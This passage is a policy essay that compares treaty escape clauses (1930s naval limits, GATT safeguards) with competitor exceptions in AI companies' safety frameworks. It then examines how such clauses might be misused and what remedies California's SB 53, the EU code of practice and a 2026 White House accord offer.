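The Harvard Crimson complained in 1936 that the treaty "bristles with so many escape clauses" that it meant relatively little.

Under Article 25, a member had to state exactly how far it would depart from the limits and why. All the members then consulted to try to keep departures to a minimum. Three months after the first notice, each was free to depart, unless they had agreed otherwise. The treaty's text required the members only to try to agree, though the historian Matthew Wright, writing for Navy General Board, believes that all of them had to consent.

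The gun limit rose automatically, without anyone using Article 25. According to Hull, in *500.A15A5/851a*, Britain planned in early 1937 to ask Japan to accept 14-inch guns and to avoid any action that would "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". Japan refused, and the limit rose to 16 inches. Wright shows that this came too late for Britain, which had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936. Three more British ships therefore received 14-inch guns, while the United States, on a later schedule, could switch to 16-inch guns. The exception did not fully protect Britain, which had already planned around the limit.

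### Raising the tonnage limit without proof

Reports then spread that Japan was building battleships well above 35,000 tons. An earlier State Department telegram, *500.A15A5/846*, mentioned possible ships of 50,000 tons and British information that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament of "persistent and cumulative reports", as recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 07 February 1938 vol 331 cc646-8* (1938).

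On 5 February 1938, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for assurances. Britain said that without a satisfactory answer by 20 February, it would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was exceeding the limits, according to the text in the Manawatu Standard's *TEXT OF NOTES* (1938).

Japan refused on 12 February. In its reply, reported in Papers Past's *NAVAL BUILDING*, Japan denied that silence was evidence of larger ships and said it was unfair to imply that it was violating treaties it had not signed. Japan offered instead to discuss limits on the total size of fleets.

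The threat of escalation prompted Japan's ambassador in London to ask privately, on his own initiative, what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. British officials wanted a statement that Japan had no ships over the limits and no plans for any, along with maximum figures, which they were willing to keep secret, and a warning of any change. The American diplomat Johnson reported in *500.A15A5 Construction/124* that the British had little hope of success, and nothing came of the approach.

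The three governments still could not show that anyone had met the condition in Article 25. France had been unable "to ascertain with certainty" what Japan was building. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the London conference, thought the United States could not certify a violation and should use Article 26 instead. But Article 26 covered only the current year's building programme, whereas Article 25 would lift the size limit for the rest of the treaty's term. The US Navy preferred Article 25, according to a memorandum by the American official Moffat in *500.A15A5 Construction/128*.

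Secretary of State Cordell Hull at first agreed with Davis, admitting on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" against Japan (*500.A15A5 Construction/127*, 1938). Later that month, he still thought Article 26 was legally safer but was willing to use Article 25 if the others agreed (*500.A15A5 Construction/133*). He proposed explaining that Japan's refusal left them no choice but to accept the reports. In effect, the governments treated secrecy as proof. They also chose Article 25, which gave them more freedom, even though they could more easily meet the condition in Article 26.

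Their suspicion was correct. Japan had laid down the battleship Yamato, designed to carry 18.1-inch guns, in November 1937, three months before the notes. Wright puts its displacement at more than 69,000 tons, while other histories usually give a standard displacement of about 64,000. Both figures are far above the roughly 43,000 tons that British and American officials had feared. If they had waited for proof, Japan would have gained a longer head start with its larger ships.

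But by the same reasoning, they would have raised the limit even if Japan had been hiding ordinary battleships. Japanese naval circles argued that a weaker navy needed secrecy, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*, and such a navy might want it whatever it was building. A company that assumes the worst about a silent rival could just as easily be wrong.

### What remained of the agreement

The United States notified the other members on 31 March 1938. It invoked Article 25 only for large battleships, leaving the limits on aircraft carriers and submarines in place. Hull initially wanted no new ceiling on battleships. At a meeting on 12 April, British officials argued that even a high limit was better than none, and the French feared that an unlimited race would spread to smaller ships. Kennedy, the American ambassador in London, reported both arguments in *500.A15A5 Construction/154*.

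In early May, Hull accepted a 45,000-ton limit and agreed to keep the 16-inch limit on guns (*500.A15A5 Construction/154*). Britain wanted a lower tonnage, partly because its home dockyards could not take the larger ships it would need. Hull replied that the choice was between 45,000 tons and no limit, but he acknowledged that the United States had accepted a limit largely because of Britain's arguments (*500.A15A5 Construction/167*).

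The three governments signed an agreement on the new limit on 30 June. Britain also announced that it would not exceed 40,000 tons for the time being, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938). Germany signed a similar agreement that day, and Italy joined in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

The clause therefore preserved a limit on battleship size, because the duty to consult had turned a demand for complete freedom into a 45,000-ton ceiling. That ceiling was low enough to constrain the US Navy. Its first sketches for a new fast battleship had started at just over 49,000 tons, but it built the Iowa class to the limit. The extra signatures probably achieved less, because Wright thinks that of the six powers working on new battleships, only Britain, France and the United States felt obliged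 to respect the limits.

The ceiling did nothing to stop Japan, and it did not last long. Bullitt (1939), the American ambassador in Paris, reported in *500.A15A5/962* that France suspended the treaty in September 1939 because it was at war with Germany. For about 14 months, the escape clause had kept a weaker version of the agreement in force among countries that were mostly willing to keep it anyway.

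### Trade safeguards and the cost of escape

A country that used the naval clause also freed the other members, but faced little other consequence. Trade negotiators added a more direct one. In the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, governments promised to keep many tariffs low. Article XIX lets a government suspend such a promise if an unforeseen surge in imports causes or threatens serious injury to domestic producers. The government must give notice and consult the exporting countries, and it can offer them compensation, such as a lower tariff on another product. If the two sides cannot agree, the exporting countries may withdraw trade benefits of roughly equal value.

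*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models how such a clause can hold an agreement together. In the model, two governments repeatedly set their trade barriers. Each benefits when the other keeps its barriers low but is tempted to protect its own industries. Neither knows in advance how strong the domestic pressure for protection will be in a given period.

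An escape clause lets a government under extreme pressure raise its trade barriers temporarily, pay an agreed penalty, and return to the agreement in good standing. Without the clause, the government breaks the agreement and cooperation collapses. A government uses the clause when its domestic gain exceeds the penalty. It pays voluntarily because it would lose more if the other government stopped cooperating. An international body therefore has to confirm that the penalty was paid, but does not have to enforce payment.

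Suppose a government's gain from protecting an industry is 2 in six years out of ten, 5 in three years, and 12 in one year of severe pressure. If it breaks the agreement, it loses future cooperation worth 10. The cost of using the clause then determines what it does:

| Cost of using the clause | What the government does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the clause every year |
| 4 | Uses it in four years out of ten |
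| 8 | Uses it only in the year of severe pressure |
| 15 | Never uses it, and breaks the agreement in the year of severe pressure |

If using the clause costs 1, the agreement is worth almost nothing to the other country. If it costs 15, a government in its worst year would be 3 worse off using the clause than complying, but 2 better off breaking the agreement (12 − 10). A government that expected such a year might refuse to sign. If using the clause costs 8, the agreement stays in force and the government can still make an exception when the pressure is greatest.

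Governments used Article XIX sparingly, notifying about 150 actions between 1950 and 1994, or little more than three a year among a growing number of members. They often protected their industries in other ways, either by persuading exporters to hold back "voluntarily", as when Japan agreed in 1981 to limit its car exports to the United States, or by imposing anti-dumping duties, which are tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices. Neither method required compensation, so governments had less reason to use Article XIX.

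When the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the GATT system in 1995, its members banned voluntary export limits of this kind. They also made the official exception less risky to use. If a safeguard follows the rules and responds to an absolute rise in imports, exporting countries cannot retaliate against it for the first three years.

Governments could still retaliate against one that broke the rules. In March 2002, the United States imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30% on steel. The WTO's appeal judges ruled against the tariffs the following year, and the European Union prepared its own tariffs on about $2 billion of American goods. The United States withdrew the steel tariffs in December 2003.

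### How far the comparison applies to AI companies

AI companies can also avoid invoking an official exception by using easier alternatives. OpenAI can rely on its baseline review, and Anthropic rewrote its policy. Making escape clauses in AI commitments harder to invoke could therefore have little effect if companies could still freely amend or reinterpret their promises.

The naval governments asked the suspected rival for an explanation before acting, which none of the AI clauses requires. Larkspur could ask Harrow whether its model helped students make a pathogen and what safeguards it had, and publish the reply or the refusal. Harrow's silence would prove nothing, but a good answer might remove the reason for an exception.

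States have much stronger ways than AI companies to deal with a member that misuses an escape clause. A government can see a foreign tariff because its own exporters pay it, and it can respond with tariffs. Larkspur cannot inspect Harrow's servers and has no trade benefits to withdraw. The naval powers were closer to AI companies in their ability to detect misuse, since they could not see into Japan's shipyards. Embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed might help AI companies detect it.

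The model also depends on an exchange between members, whereas a company usually makes the promises in its safety framework on its own. If Larkspur weakens its safeguards, Harrow has no reason to punish it. Customers, employees or regulators might, but Larkspur cannot know in advance how severe the penalty would be, and it may be close to zero. A joint pause among several developers would be more like a trade agreement, because each would have something to lose if the others stopped cooperating.

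A larger battleship also helped a country defend itself against Japan's battleships, but weakening the misuse protections on Larkspur's model would not protect anyone from Harrow's model. The naval case is therefore a better argument for continuing to develop defensive abilities than for lowering safeguards.

AI also leaves less time to consult and less room to correct mistakes. Japan took about four years to build the Yamato, so the other powers lost little by spending three months in talks, but a rival AI developer could gain a good deal in that time. The United States withdrew its steel tariffs, but a company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them.

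## How a clause can be invoked too readily or dishonestly

The naval powers had to notify each other before they used an exception. AI companies have set their own conditions for using an escape clause, some demanding and others minimal.

| Clause | Trigger | Evidence required | Who decides | Who must be told | What stays in force | Invoked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals' model clause, 2023 | Other developers create an unacceptable risk, and other remedies have failed | The developer's own belief | The developer | Employees, board and state authorities | Testing and protective measures | No known use |
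| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless project | A "compelling case" | The board, after consulting government and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Government, and the public where possible | Not specified | No public record |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | Not specified | The board, after consulting the trust | Readers of the amended policy | Not specified | No public record |
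| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, and a finding that overall risk would not meaningfully rise | OpenAI's leaders | The public | Safeguards stronger than the rival's | No public record |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Comparable public models have weaker protection | The company's own assessment | The company, with an internal review | Nobody in particular | Protection the company judges adequate | Unknown |
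| Meta, 2025 (partly kept in 2026) | Another model would enable the same attack | A comparison with existing models | Senior managers, with experts | Nobody in particular | Nothing fixed in 2025; safeguards before release in 2026 | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic has no clear lead and lacks strong evidence that all its close rivals are safe | None | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | The public, if Anthropic relies on marginal risk while industry-wide risk is high | Its unconditional plans | Applies by default |

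A company can misuse any of these clauses in good or bad faith. Outsiders will often be unable to tell which, because the company holds most of the evidence.

### Misjudging a rival

Larkspur can try to break through the refusals on Harrow's public model, but it cannot see how Harrow guards its weights or watches for suspicious accounts, and those may be Harrow's stronger protections. A finding that Harrow is careless would also let Larkspur launch sooner, so even if nobody lies, Larkspur's staff may check that finding less carefully than they would check the opposite one.

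The danger grows with the number of rivals, because a single careless developer is enough to invoke several of the clauses. Suppose Larkspur wrongly judges a careful developer to be careless 30% of the time. If it has three rivals, all of them careful, the chance that it misjudges at least one is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). If a second team with independent evidence must also find the same rival careless, the error rate falls to 9% per rival, and the chance of misjudging at least one of the three falls to about 25%.

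A defender of the clauses could reply that if a company had to be certain of a rival's conduct before invoking one, a secretive rival could block the exception forever. Britain and the United States correctly suspected that Japan was building oversized battleships, but they never proved it. This reply is fair for steps that a company can reverse. If Larkspur turns out to have been wrong about Harrow, it can restore a filter within days, though it cannot undo an attack carried out in the meantime.

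Harrow could also help prevent the mistake. In its current policy, Anthropic hopes that developers will invest in "legible demonstrations", evidence that outsiders can follow, that they take safety seriously. Larkspur could ask Harrow for an explanation before acting, as the naval powers did, with a ten-day deadline to keep the delay short. A careful developer would have good reason to reply.

### Two careful companies that drag each other down

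Errors do more damage when two companies make them about each other. Suppose Larkspur and a second careful developer, Tansy, both keep their safeguards at level 8 on an agreed scale. Each has a clause that lets it drop to one level above a less careful rival. Each also believes the other's safeguards are two levels lower than they are.

At the first review, Larkspur wrongly believes that Tansy is at level 6, so it moves down to 7. Tansy makes the same mistake about Larkspur and also moves down to 7. At the next review, each believes that the other is at 5 and moves down to 6. Neither meant to race, and each can honestly claim to be the more careful developer.

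Now suppose that an auditor who has seen both companies gives each the true figure for the other:

| Review | True level of both | What each believes about the other | New level of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Second | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Third, with accurate information | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Fourth, with accurate information | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Accurate information stops the slide and then reverses it, because each company has promised to stay one level above the other. Their safeguards rise until they reach level 8, which both companies require when no exception applies. But this happens only if the promise to stay ahead still applies after a company has loosened its safeguards. OpenAI's clause contains such a promise, but Anthropic's 2024 note did not, so two companies with Anthropic's note could have stayed at level 6 even after getting accurate information.

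The slide continues whenever the two companies' combined errors are larger than their combined margins. Here the errors total four levels and the margins total two. If each company underestimated the other by only one level, both would stay at 8. Even if Tansy sees Larkspur accurately, both companies slide, though more slowly, if Larkspur underestimates Tansy by three levels. If Larkspur underestimates Tansy by two, Larkspur drops to 7 and stays there, and Tansy stays at 8.

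Real clauses have other conditions that might prevent this. OpenAI must judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and it must announce what it has done, which gives the other company a chance to object. But a drop of one level may look harmless at every review, even though four such drops would halve the protection. OpenAI also does not promise to name the rival, so under the same terms Tansy might not realise that Larkspur's announcement concerned it. Tansy would learn only that Larkspur had weakened its safeguards, which would seem to confirm its low opinion of Larkspur.

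There is no public record of such a slide. OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their security in 2026, and Anthropic has promised to match a rival's better safeguards where it can do so at a similar cost, which would make its own safeguards stronger.

### Exceptions that nobody announces

A company that wants to avoid attention has little reason to invoke a clause. Suppose Harrow has just released its unprotected model, and Larkspur wants to launch without waiting for its repair. Larkspur could change its threshold from "real help" with a pathogen to "decisive help". It could keep the threshold and conclude that the student trial was too small to show that the model had crossed it. Or it could rewrite the policy so that the threshold no longer leads to a pause. In each case, Harrow's release may be the true reason, but Larkspur never has to say so.

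The incentive exists even when no rival is involved. Karnofsky, for example, felt pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models had not crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund also found that Anthropic, without explanation, dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of dangers in version 3.0, along with references to cyberattacks, which had been under assessment but were never a formal category. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these dangers unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Nothing indicates that a competitor influenced the decision, but readers cannot rule it out without a stated reason.

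However, companies need to be free to revise crude early tests, or they might miss a real danger that those tests did not cover.

A company could remain free to change its safety rules and still show the effect of a change by reporting each model's result under both the old rule and the new one for the next few releases. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, readers would know that the change had altered the outcome and could judge the reasons for it. This would take little extra work if the old tests still exist. Reporting both results would not help if the company changed how it judged a result without changing any written rule, which only someone with access to the evidence could detect.

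### The promise in the headline and the exception in the footnote

A firm promise to pause can help a company recruit people who worry about AI, reassure its customers, and persuade officials that they need not regulate yet. A large exception makes the promise worth less, but if few people read that far, the company can get most of these benefits without being bound to pause.

Anthropic's documents show how this can happen without any false statement. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an account of its practices for the UK government, Anthropic described its commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. It opened the second generation of the policy by calling it a "first-of-its-kind public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but put the exception for careless rivals in a footnote. Williams and Freund point out that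 this exception made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle, whatever its readers believed.

The company's best defence is that it published the exception, so anyone who relied on the promise could have read it. This is partly why Williams and Freund were less troubled than others by the end of the promise. The defence would be stronger if the exception had been minor. When an exception can cancel the main promise, a company can expect people who know only the promise to be misled.

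A fair test is whether the people who relied on a promise would be surprised to learn of the exception. Larkspur could pass it by stating the promise and the exception in the same sentence: "We will not release a model above this threshold without these safeguards, unless a rival has already released a similar model without them." Fewer people would admire Larkspur for this commitment, but those who did would know its actual policy.

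Outsiders who grade companies can add to the problem if they give credit for a headline commitment alone. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn of "safety washing", where companies overstate how good their frameworks are. They doubt that the public could detect this without independent checks, because the subject is so technical. Their rubric therefore separates whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it from whether the company will follow it, two questions that a single score can blur.

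### How well companies keep their frameworks

The public evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks is thin, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. The fullest account is Anthropic's review of the first year of its policy, published in October 2024. It reported four shortfalls:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks in a test of autonomy without amending the policy, although on one reading the policy required an amendment.
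- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- It had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that none of these had created more than a minimal risk, and outsiders would probably not have learned of them if the company had not disclosed them. In the new version of the policy, it doubled the interval between tests to six months, clarified the rule on amendments, and replaced the sixfold buffer with a more general requirement. It had good arguments for these changes, since frequent deadlines had led to hurried tests and its methods could not reliably measure such a buffer. Still, a company that misses a standard and then relaxes it will have a clean record the following year even if it has become no more careful.

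Anthropic has also kept promises that were inconvenient. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it wrote one for Opus 4.6. By April 2026, it had met two of the goals in its new safety roadmap, though one of them only required starting a set of ambitious security research projects, not completing them.

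Less is known about the other companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to company emails the newspaper saw, executives had also called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. This suggests that commercial pressure affected safety work but does not establish that OpenAI broke its framework.

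Anthropic has admitted the most shortfalls, but this doesn't show that it complies worst, because a company that publishes no review of its own conduct reports none. Stronger evidence would have to come from people with inside access to the companies. Alaga and colleagues suggest that graders could use surveys, workshops or audits, but only an auditor would have access to confidential information and key staff.

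Anthropic now promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewer will check whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. Employees may notice more than the reviewer does, and they can report possible violations anonymously. Anthropic updates its board on these reports every quarter. But until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to read its Risk Reports in full. Now at least 200 people are, and other staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic made the change to protect highly sensitive information as the company grew, but some of what it now withholds may be relevant to the risk.

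### Which remedy addresses which misuse

No single remedy deals with all four kinds of misuse.

| Remedy | Misjudging a rival | Mutual loosening | Silent use | Misleading headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Helps if it names the rival | Helps if it names the rival | Only if it also covers changed thresholds and findings | Helps, but late |
| Outside review of the trigger | Helps most | Helps most, if the reviewer sees both companies | Little, because the company declares no trigger | Little |
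| Board consent | Little | Little | Some, if the board must approve changes | Little |
| Government consent | Helps if the government knows more | Helps if it oversees both companies | Little | Little |
| Fixed minimum | Limits the harm | Stops the slide at the minimum | Helps if the company cannot easily amend it | Gives people a promise they can rely on |
| Expiry date | Limits how long the error lasts | Forces a new look, but may repeat the error | None | None |

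**Outside review** depends on what the reviewers can see. Anthropic has set sensible rules for those who review its Risk Reports. They must have no financial interest in the company, must not depend entirely on AI developers for their livelihood, and are free to publish criticism. They see the report with almost no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. But such a reviewer learns about a rival mainly through Anthropic's account of it. To confirm that Harrow was careless, Larkspur's reviewer would need access to Harrow, which Harrow has no duty to give. The mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed for joint pauses would solve this problem, and could also supply the accurate figures that stopped the slide in the example.

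Board consent makes named people responsible for a decision, but they usually rely on the same evidence as the managers who want to go ahead.

A government can demand information from both companies, which no board can do. But requiring its consent is a useful check only if it is willing to refuse. Duball reports that President Trump continues to oppose federal AI legislation. An administration that fears losing to China might approve every request. Officials may also take longer to decide than a rival takes to release its next model.

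**A fixed minimum** works even if everyone's information is wrong. If Larkspur and Tansy had both promised never to go below level 7, they would have lost only one level. Anthropic's plan to maintain or improve its existing biological protections whatever its rivals do is a minimum of this kind, although the company could amend it. But a minimum may achieve little once anyone can download an equally dangerous model. That drawback seems acceptable if the minimum covers only protections that take little effort, but not if it requires years of security work.

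An expiry date can keep a company from relying on an exception after its rival has improved. Suppose Larkspur relaxes its safeguards because its rival Harrow has weak ones, and the exception lapses after 90 days unless Larkspur proves its case again. If Harrow has repaired its safeguards by then, Larkspur must restore its own. World trade rules also set expiry dates, normally limiting a safeguard tariff to four years. An expiry date achieves little if the company can renew the exception on the same unchecked evidence.

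Silent use is the hardest to prevent, because most of these remedies take effect only when a company declares that it is using a clause. A better rule would require a company to announce and explain any release of a model with weaker safeguards than its framework would have required a year earlier. The rule would apply whether the company had used a clause, moved a threshold or rewritten the framework. Larkspur could still launch its model, but it could not present the launch as routine.

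### California's SB 53

California law now requires some of these remedies. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

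The Act also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its own framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Larkspur could therefore make an honest, reasonable mistake about its model without breaking the law, but it could not tell the public that a model was below a threshold when its own staff had concluded otherwise. The law protects employees who assess such risks if they report violations, which makes it riskier for the company to make an exception without disclosing it.

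SB 53 does not forbid a competitor clause or set a minimum level of safeguards. If Larkspur's framework allows weaker safeguards when a rival is careless, a truthful use of the clause complies with the framework. If the framework has no such clause, Larkspur can add one and publish its reasons up to 30 days later, perhaps after the launch. However, the Act's definition of catastrophic risk favours a fixed baseline. It excludes information that people could already find in a similar form, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model. Larkspur therefore cannot use this exclusion for its model's answers just because a rival's chatbot gives similar ones.

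The penalties are small for companies of this size. Stelling and colleagues note that fines are capped at $1 million per violation, and that it remains unclear what counts as violating a framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek these fines.

It is also unclear which promises the law covers. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document to meet their legal duties, separate from the older voluntary framework that contains the provisions on competitors. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary but adds that the policy may serve some regulatory requirements. A court might decide that the duty to comply covers only the legal document. The ban on misleading statements is wider, covering what a company tells the public about catastrophic risk in any setting. A prominent promise with an obscure exception might conceivably violate that ban, but this is untested.

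### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that signs the chapter on safety and security must define in advance the level of risk it accepts, and it may proceed with a model only if the risks from that model are acceptable. The code makes no exception for companies with careless rivals. If Harrow releases a dangerous model, Larkspur must still reduce the risk from its own model.

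When a company assesses its model under the code, the general evidence it gathers about risk may include market analyses of what competing models can do. The company may also do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference can be a rival's model, but only if its risks are acceptable and the company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. By contrast, a competitor clause gives a company more freedom when a rival is dangerous or secretive.

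Larkspur would still have some room to use Harrow as an excuse, because each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It might argue that its model adds little danger when Harrow's already exists. But it would have to defend this argument to the EU's AI Office, which receives the full framework, and any update, within five business days of the company confirming it. The company must record what it changed and why, and assess at least once a year whether it has followed the framework. The public may see only a summary, so the regulator could know about a change that the public doesn't. SB 53 relies more on public disclosure.

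The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violating the AI Act. That is far more than California's $1 million. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. None of its four layers of control depends on what rivals do. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the US law firm Crowell & Moring, lists them: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the others' reports.

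According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This would help catch a company that claims to have safeguards it does not have, but it would not show whether the safeguards were strong enough or whether the company had good reason to weaken them. If Larkspur lowered its standard in June because of Harrow, and the weaker filters worked as designed in December, Larkspur could pass the audit.

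The audits would not necessarily correct what companies believe about each other, either. The accord directs the findings to each company's own board committee and does not require publication. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that there is no common auditor or single testing method, so even published results might be hard to compare. Larkspur and Tansy could both pass their audits every year and still underestimate each other.

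The government announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The companies have at least accepted some dates. CNA reported that, besides the deadline for hiring auditors, they agreed on 3 December to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim for a first board committee review by the same day. If those standards are specific and the same for all six companies, they could provide the fixed minimum that most of the clauses lack.

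The signatories also plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. These meetings could give them accurate information about each other, which the audits do not provide, but Crowell & Moring warn that they may raise antitrust concerns. State law may be a safer route to comparable audits. Illinois requires safety audits, and in October 2026 California adopted a process for validating AI auditors.
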